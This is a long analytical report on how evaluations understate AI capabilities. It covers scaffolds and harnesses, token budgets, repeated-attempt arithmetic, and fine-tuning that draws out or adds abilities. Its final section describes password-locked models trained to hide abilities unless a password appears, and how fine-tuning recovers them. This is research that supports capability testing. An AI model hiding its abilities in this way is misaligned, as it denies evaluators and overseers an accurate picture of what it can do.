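METR (formerly ARC Evals), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made an early attempt to measure these effects. In 2024 it published a study of how much "post-training enhancements" had improved agents built on GPT-4, to learn how large a safety margin a test should include for improvements made after it.

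The four scaffolds increased in complexity, roughly following their developers' progress over the previous year. The simplest could run only bash and Python. The next used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls, and the third added file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

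METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in coding, system administration and question answering. With the simplest scaffold, the raw model solved 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30%. METR's most elaborate scaffold raised the released version's score to 38%. This may be a small gain from scaffolding after release, but it was not statistically significant, because the 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of about six points. The larger rise from 5% to 30% came from changes to the weights, although METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

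METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has competently trained the model for agent work. A different scaffold can apparently make an agent worse quite easily, since two public ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. METR noted that it might have underestimated the possible improvement, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and left many obvious techniques untried.

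### The GAIA comparison

Starace fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested newer models on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in the three designs on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each and private reasoning switched off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. A software fault ended some of the Claude attempts early. Those attempts are excluded from the main figures and counted as wrong in the figures in brackets.

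| Model | Reason-and-act | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 (69.8) | 82.4 (65.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 (62.0) | 71.0 (59.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 (42.6) | 24.5 (22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The headline result, a 28-point gap for Opus between reason-and-act and planner-actor-rater, leaves out attempts that ended in a software error. Anthropic's interface had begun to return an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning designs. If those attempts count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because the error arose after the scaffold had removed earlier web addresses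 from the history, which happens in long runs, and long runs probably go with hard questions. The true gap therefore probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

The designs also had different tools. Starace ran the reason-and-act loop unmodified from a standard software package, with a browser that the model steers from page to page. The two planning designs had a web search tool and a text editor instead. The gap for Opus could come from the search tool, the planning or both.

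Only the two planning designs have the same tools, so comparing them shows the effect of the loop alone. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 show no clear difference between the two. Haiku does 26 points better with planner-actor-rater (20 if the lost attempts count as wrong), and Gemini does 11 points better with planner-then-executor. The design of the loop does seem to matter, but for different models than the headline result suggests.

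Starace had also predicted that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents, but it did not, although only 16 questions had attachments. Averaged over the models at Level 2, reason-and-act made 22 tool calls per attempt, while the two planning designs made 8.8 and 6.4. When a tool had failed, reason-and-act still reached a correct answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% and 51% for the planning designs. These figures are consistent with planning and review helping a model to recover, but they don't show that better recovery caused the better scores, because the planning designs also had higher average accuracy overall and steering a browser probably takes more calls than searching.

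All three designs draw on ideas that were already in use when these models came out. So where one of them beats the standard loop, the result suggests that the test using the standard loop was under-equipped, rather than that the model's capabilities grew later.

### Costs on a public leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for scaffold effects in a larger set of existing results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records accuracy and cost for 18 models on benchmarks in coding, web browsing and science. It usually runs each model both in a general scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code, and in one designed for the benchmark.

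In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the fall in the price of a given level of AI performance, which they estimate at about tenfold a year. At that rate, switching to the specialised scaffold would be worth about two years of progress. The scaffold comparison uses the best results available at each price, which can come from different models. Part of a hundredfold gap may therefore reflect a cheaper model that does well in one scaffold.

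The effects of scaffolds varied by benchmark and model. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. After controlling for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are all relative to one general scaffold. Many of the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. They also had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds have improved, so they cannot separate later gains from the effects of under-equipped tests. Some evidence on whether scaffolds have improved comes from an experiment, described by Liu and Han, in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one model in 35 consecutive releases of the same coding harness. The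 score did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

### Coding studies that find little

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no clear evidence that models do better in their own maker's harness than in a neutral one, although developers of coding agents often suppose they do. The study used 80 private programming tasks, which the models could not have seen in public training data. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one (a difference of −1.25 points, 95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one (a difference of +1.25 points, 95% interval −4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are wide enough that either type of harness could have an advantage of several points. The task pool is also unusual, because Arjmandi deliberately included every task on which the two makers' systems' results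 had differed in an earlier round.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved between 48% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 between 38% and 46%. Only the largest of these differences came close to statistical significance. The harnesses failed in different ways. Goose most often stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. OpenCode also used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

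Neither study repeated its runs enough to show how much a score changes by chance. Liu and Han measured this variation as their main control. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then reran many of these combinations unchanged. Switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating a run, while switching the model changed 26%.

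On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. Averaged over four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800 and offers only bash.

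### Why the results differ

The quality of the weaker scaffold explains much of the disagreement. The harnesses in these coding studies are mostly finished products whose makers have already fixed the obvious faults, so they leave less room for improvement than weaker baselines do. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. The version that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the version that kept the full history solved 43.

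The effect of the harness also depends on the type of task. Arjmandi's average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from real software projects and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems is a small sample, but a statistical test suggests that chance alone would rarely produce so large a contrast. On GAIA, a poor search tool can keep an agent from finding the fact it needs. Coding harnesses all let the agent run commands on the project's files, which may be one reason they differ less.

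A scaffold that suits one family of models may work poorly with another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Liu and Han traced the gap mainly to replies that reached a length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue such a reply and OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than two on the larger set. On GAIA, planner-actor-rater beat the standard loop for all three Claude models at Level 2, but not clearly for Gemini or GPT-5.5.

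Some studies emphasise accuracy and others cost, but cost varies far more between harnesses. A harness can resend a long history at every step, which raises its cost, and still solve the same tasks. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

Cost figures are also easy to get wrong. Arjmandi's first version counted some stored input tokens twice and estimated that the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task for Opus. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times. The 40-fold difference that Vats and Golev report may also be unreliable. Their figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too few for a harness that has to resend its instructions and history each time, so Goose's counter may be leaving out some tokens. Vats and Golev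 say that differences in token accounting may explain part of the gap.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

If better models can plan and correct themselves without help, the gains from scaffolds should shrink as models improve. Several results fit this. Hu and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified scores for OpenHands and a minimal harness. OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own runs on SWE-bench Pro, the advantage of OpenCode over the minimal harness fell from about 6 points for an older Qwen model to 2.7 for the newest. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a simple harness that keeps the model's reasoning.

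Fan and colleagues found that a planning tool helps weaker and stronger models in different ways. It helped weaker models keep going long enough to attempt a fix, which raised both their success rate and their costs. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with the tool as without it, but spent less on needless checks after the fix.

On harder tasks the pattern can reverse. In Hu and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, weaker models gained little from OpenCode, while the strongest gained consistently. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1 to 52.5. Writing a whole project leaves plenty of room for improvement, and a model must be fairly capable to use a complicated harness. Compressing the history lowered even these strong models' scores by 4 to 5 points, and general-purpose helper agents also lowered them. Helpers designed for the task gave the largest gains of any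 single component.

Starace's results show both patterns. At Level 1, with faulty attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst design is 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as expected if stronger models need less help. However, Opus answers more than 80% of the Level 1 questions in every design, so it has little left to gain there. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28, but the difference in tools makes this weaker evidence that scaffolds still matter for strong models.

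In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an AI system repeatedly rewrote a harness for research tasks while using Gemini 3 Flash. The rewritten harness improved all three models tested on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems. With it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 points, more than the 1,796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the original harness. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where Fable 5's score barely changed. The new harness was written after Gemini 3 Flash became available, so the model's improvement may well reflect a capability revealed after release, unless someone already had a better harness than the original.

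A weak model with a scaffold can outperform a stronger model without one, partly because the scaffold does some of the reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these, it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. The scaffolds helped most where the builder model could turn the reasoning into fixed program steps, so some of the improvement came from the builder model, not the small model's weights.

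Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but concede that future models might build the tools they need themselves. The evidence so far favours the narrower conclusion that the benefit of scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks usually shrinks as models approach the top score, but can return when the tasks get harder. A small scaffold effect on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the effect on work that models still mostly fail.

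### Choosing the best of many scaffolds

Reporting only the best of many setups biases the result upward, because the highest score tends to come from a setup that was lucky as well as good. Suppose *K* scaffolds are equally good and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation *σ*. On average, the best score will exceed the true one by *σ* times the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is 0.85 for three scaffolds and 1.54 for ten. If *σ* is 4 points, the best of ten would look about 6 points better than it is.

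The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is even more prone to this because it cannot be negative. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, Starace reports a gap of 5.8 points with an interval from 1.9 to 13.2. The interval excludes zero even though none of the three comparisons between individual scaffolds shows a clear difference.

The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another. This also guards against designers fitting a scaffold to particular tasks, which Gundlach and colleagues suspect happened with some specialised scaffolds on the leaderboard. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) counts an improvement as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on tasks the agent never saw while revising its harness, and as "task fitting" to the extent that it doesn't.

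Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, ran such a test with the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Each model wrote a complete harness and used it to play five development games. It then received its own code, a record of play, the scores and the costs, and revised the harness. After a second round of revision, the researchers tested all three versions on 20 games not used in development. They repeated this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 independent series of harnesses and 2,025 games played.

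Two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on unfamiliar games, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Since the interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish an average gain on unfamiliar games. It does not rule out a modest gain, because with 27 series it could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more. The difference between the two average gains, 5.62 points, is better established (1.78 to 9.77), so testing only on the development games would have overstated the gain on unfamiliar ones, threefold by these estimates.

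The average gain was small, but some series changed a lot in both directions. One rose from 29 to 54 points on the unfamiliar games, and another fell from 44 to 22. Ten runs of a single unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points, so luck explains many of the smaller changes but not the large ones. All 54 revisions altered the harness, although the models were free to leave it unchanged. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked the version with the best development score in each series, the average gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

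People have so far designed better harnesses than the models have. With Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, Tycho, a harness designed by researchers, scored 100 on every public game, while the twice-revised harnesses the model wrote averaged 40 on the 20 unfamiliar ones. But Tycho's designers used all the public games to choose among versions, so its score is not a held-out result.

Other methods of automatic revision have produced gains on new tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* appears to have tried at least 85 versions of its harness, judging by how they are numbered, whereas Lehmann and Vahdati allowed two revisions. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a method that revises both the harness and the criteria for judging it. On held-out tasks in five fields, it beat the strongest rival method by 4.5 points with one model and 5.3 with another. In *Agent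 Plasticity* (2026), models revised their own stored notes and programs over repeated rounds of chess, Go and other games. Some models made large, lasting gains on games they had not practised, while others changed little.

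## Token budgets and repeated attempts

Even with the same scaffold and tools, a model's score depends on how many tokens the test allows. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Epoch AI ends a run at one million tokens even if the model has not submitted an answer. With a larger budget, the model could work for longer or start again.

### Capability curves

A capability curve shows how a model's success rate changes with the number of tokens it may use on each task. Testers draw one by giving every attempt a large budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed within one million tokens and another 15 succeed between one and ten million. The curve then passes through 30% at one million tokens and 45% at ten million. Testers who stopped every attempt at one million tokens would have counted those 15 as failures.

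If the score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model would achieve in that setup with more tokens. If the score levels off, the model still may not have reached its limit, because a cap on turns or poor handling of the context can also stop the score from rising.

Testers can use a larger token budget for one long serial attempt or for many short parallel ones. In a serial attempt, the model can build on earlier work and correct its mistakes. Compaction keeps the history within the context window. Parallel attempts each start afresh, so an early mistake spoils only that attempt.

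### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success, given by the pass@k formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, is 64% in 20 attempts and 99.4% in 100. A single attempt would usually miss an ability that 100 attempts would almost certainly reveal.

This calculation needs the success rate on a single problem, but benchmarks report an average over many. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average is 50%, and the formula predicts 75% after two attempts, but the true figure is still 50%. Similarly, a 5% average could come from a model that always solves five problems in 100 and never solves the others, and its score would still be 5% after 100 attempts.

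Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula can overestimate, but never underestimate, the share of problems solved at least once in n attempts when it uses the average success rate across problems. If θ is the success rate on a randomly chosen problem, the actual share is 1 − E[(1 − θ)^n], which is never more than the formula's estimate of 1 − (1 − E[θ])^n. Attempts at the same problem tend to fail together because some problems are harder than others. In five sessions with one small model, the success rate on each problem hardly changed, so difficulty explained nearly all of the correlation between attempts. For agents, a broken tool or a missing file could also make every attempt fail.

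The formula can greatly overestimate the gain from repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on the private FrontierMath problems. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run, so the formula predicts that it would solve more than 99.9% at least once in 32 runs. It actually solved 46%. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added 1.5.

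Epoch AI then ran the model 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. The model might still be able to solve them occasionally, because a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts would go unsolved in 132 attempts in total 88% of the time. Web search may have helped where repetition did not, since ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that had it, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

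### Recognising the right answer

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 maths problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%, compared with about 27% for a single answer. The accuracy of the most common answer stopped improving after about 64 attempts.

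More votes can make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. One attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote over a thousand attempts will almost always choose the common wrong answer.

When a model makes several attempts, the method for choosing among them can matter as much as the attempts themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had each of five inexpensive models write three programs per problem for 100 programming problems, then pick one to submit. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, fewer than the 66 it solved with a single attempt. For 27 of the 33 problems where it wrote a correct program but didn't submit one, the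 selection step returned no valid choice. Picking the program that passed the most public examples would have raised GLM-5's total to 87 and the five models' combined total from 376 to 453 out of 500.

The maths problems came with no such examples. Qwen3-Next found the right answer to 38 of 60 problems but submitted the right answer to only 30, one fewer than with a single attempt. A score that counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct therefore describes what a user with a reliable checker could get.

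Agents face a further difficulty because they cannot simply discard an attempt that has sent an email or deleted a file. Yang and colleagues therefore had agents compare several plans and carry out only one. This did not raise the average score on either kind of agent task, but some models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps.

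### AISI's budget experiments

Early in 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments conducted with the security firm Irregular. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely.

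*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from AISI (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), covers seven benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks in one simple reason-and-act scaffold. The scaffold used compaction and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt, but stopped a run when the model kept repeating the same answer. Results for the other two benchmarks, both on security, came from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

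On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. In the attempts with feedback, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct one. In the others, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

In the table, the usual budget is the highest budget typical of published tests, and the gain is the average rise in score from that budget to the tested one. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

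| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Curves at the tested budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | mixed |
| FrontierMath (12 public problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | newer models mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | mostly flat |
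| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | all six flat |
| Cyber CTFs (71 short security tasks) | – | 50 million | – | all ten rising |
| The Last Ones (one long security exercise) | – | 100 million | – | three of five rising |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on 12 problems and varies widely between models.

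A curve can also count as "rising" after a very small gain. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, at the end, it gains less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, a model made 430 attempts in each condition, and two successes in the second half of the budget would be enough for its curve to count as rising. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because a model can level off at a low score, as the oldest model did on The Last Ones, or near the top, as the newest did.

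Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. In real use, a programmer's tests might provide this kind of feedback, but nobody can provide it for a question whose answer is unknown.

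Even the scores without feedback are lenient, because they count a task as solved if any submission was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

### One long attempt or several

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. An agent on TerminalBench needs many tokens to make any progress, so splitting a small budget leaves each attempt too short. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten attempts than with one.

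On HealthBench, splitting the budget raised the share of answers above a set threshold from 50.1% to 78.4%, but part of this rise is probably noise. Another language model grades the answers, and its scores often differed noticeably from those of two stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues expect these errors to cancel out because they went in both directions about equally. But when only one of ten attempts has to pass, a grade that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low often makes no difference.

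*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) studied tasks with no known best solution, where every submission receives a numerical score. It measured progress in Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If attempts are independent, each is equally likely to be the best overall, so the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m). These odds of n to m correspond to a lead of 400 log₁₀(n/m) points, so making ten times as many independent attempts adds 400 points on any task.

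Liu and colleagues compared four agents against this standard, giving them 14 problems and up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but over all 14 problems, every agent had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. Once an agent falls below it, starting a new attempt is a better use of tokens than continuing the current one.

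For one agent on a packing puzzle, the crossover came at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions. Three sessions beat one session by 264 points (an 82% chance of a better result) and ten sessions by 355 points (89%). The rule also worked on a second benchmark. However, Liu and colleagues had to measure the crossover on each task before applying the rule, and crossovers for a whole benchmark did not predict those for single tasks.

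They suggest that in a long session, an agent commits early to an approach and later has trouble abandoning it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that try to improve other models by further training. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining tokens, about 11 million, added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents mostly spent extra tokens refining their initial strategy.

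### The July summary and time horizons

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarised this research for a wider audience. It reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The table shows much smaller gains, but from higher starting budgets of 7.3 and 16 million tokens.

AISI doesn't say whether the 25% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The summary also reports a rise of about 22% on maths and academic tasks, which suggests that both figures are relative. In the June paper, scores rose by only 11.7 points on FrontierMath between 1 and 10 million tokens, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam even when starting from 64,000, so an average rise of 22 points would be impossible on the same data. If the 25% is relative, the TerminalBench score would have risen by about 13 points,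 from roughly 53% to 66%.

The summary also gives 80% time horizons for AISI's short security tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that this is about 2 hours for the best current models with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours, and that only six would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. In May, AISI found that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It kept the cap so that it could compare models, but acknowledged that this understated what they could do. There is therefore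 much stronger evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon than there is for the size of the increase.

Budgets also affect how fast AI appears to improve. AISI found that time horizons across the past year's models grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 with the smaller one. Growth is faster because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the larger budget.

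### Larger tasks or more effort on the same task

A model may use more tokens because it is putting more effort into the same task, or because it is doing a larger task that would also take a person longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two by comparing the model's cost with a person's.

Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour job and $1,000 for a ten-hour job. A model that costs $1 to run on the first job and $10 on the second costs 1% of the human price both times. If $10 is instead spent running it on the one-hour job to improve its chance of success, it costs 10% of the human price. Redwood Research calls only this increase in relative cost inference scaling. Progress of this kind eventually runs out because the model becomes as expensive as the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025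 came from larger tasks at a similar relative cost, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

For 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a person would take. The relationship fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, so the agent's cost relative to the person's stays the same. An exponent of 1 would support Redwood Research's view.

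However, those exponents don't fit AISI's own example, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week of work takes billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1 it would take only millions or tens of millions of tokens. Reaching billions would require an exponent well above 1, and the relative cost would then rise steeply with the length of the task. AISI plans to publish the full analysis.

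A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the task The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. Some late successes on a rising capability curve can therefore come from long tasks that finally had enough tokens, and others from further tries at short ones.

### Falling prices

AISI's security runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $10 run succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average, which is too expensive if a person would do the job for $100. If token prices fell by 90%, each success would cost $20, and the same method would be much cheaper than hiring the person.

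Prices have fallen at least that fast by some measures. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. For GPT-4's performance on a set of advanced science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Newer models may use more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer can fall more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running whole benchmarks and also found a rapid fall. The paper cites earlier estimates, including a 24.5-fold annual fall in the cost of a correct answer on one maths benchmark but only a 3.2-fold fall on a harder one.

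These figures mostly compare different models, so they overstate how quickly a fixed set of weights becomes cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that costs fall partly because small new models match large older ones, and partly because newer models need less computation to reach the same result. Only some of the savings, such as those from better software for running models, make the original weights cheaper to use. Someone who only needs a task done, with any model, can benefit from all of them.

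A price cut can change which setup makes sense. In Yang and colleagues' maths tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 problems by generating three answers and choosing one, at a peak-rate cost of 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt at each, for 10.3 cents per problem, so it was both more accurate and cheaper. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half the peak rate, its setup costs 8.8 cents per problem, making it cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

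Whether a setup counts as feasible therefore depends partly on its price. If a token budget becomes affordable only after a model's release, the improvement it brings is a later gain, even if the scaffold and prompt are no better. But AISI's larger budgets cost about $10 a run, which many customers could already afford, so its results mostly show that tests with small budgets gave models too few tokens.

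## Fine-tuning that draws out an ability or adds one

Unlike a new prompt, tool, scaffold or token budget, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A fine-tuned model may therefore score better either because the training drew out an ability it already had (elicitation) or because the training added a new one (teaching). The difference affects how easily other people could get the same result, because elicitation may take a handful of examples and little computing power, whereas teaching requires enough data to supply the ability.

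If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it after release. Otherwise, only the developer and any customers it permits can do so, and those customers usually have to use an online service that limits the available methods. METR had only this limited access when it fine-tuned GPT-4.

### Testing the signs on a known ability

Three signs might show that a model had an ability before fine-tuning: a small amount of data is enough to produce it, the gain spreads to tasks outside the training data, or the original model already succeeds in a few of many attempts. Checking whether these signs are reliable requires a model whose hidden abilities are known.

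Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and compared its performance with what it could do when given the password.

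On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, even though the ability was known to be present there too. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer is more informative than a single letter. Needing more data is therefore weak evidence that an ability was missing. Needing only a little data doesn't prove that the ability was there either, since a single training example can teach a model a new phone number that it could not have known.

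The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it outperformed Llama 7B but often did far worse than it did with the password, however many answers they used. A tester with only mediocre demonstrations could therefore underestimate a model.

Gains from fine-tuning can also spread to tasks outside the training data. Training on one category of maths problem unlocked the others, and training on code or maths alone improved performance on both, even when each had its own password. Coding demonstrations contain no solutions to maths problems, so the improvement in maths after training on code is good evidence that the model already had the ability. But training on subjects outside the locked set worked poorly, so training on something else does not always bring out a hidden ability. A newly taught ability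 can also spread, as when a model learns to carry digits from some sums and uses the method on others.

Repeated attempts can miss an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding but did worse on maths. The locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at maths, so it produced few correct solutions to reinforce. The ability was certainly in the weights, but repeated attempts rarely revealed it. Conversely, a rare success may be a lucky guess rather than evidence of an ability.

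*The Elicitation Game* also used models that showed an ability only when given a password. It compared several ways of recovering the ability, and fine-tuning worked best.

### Locked and naturally latent abilities

A deliberately locked ability may be easier to recover than one that is latent for ordinary reasons. The lock can depend only on whether a password is present, while a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models specifically to do the task well when given the password, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to recover. The weak model had also learned to imitate the strong one's answers, which gave reinforcement learning some useful attempts to start from, whereas a naturally latent ability might offer none.

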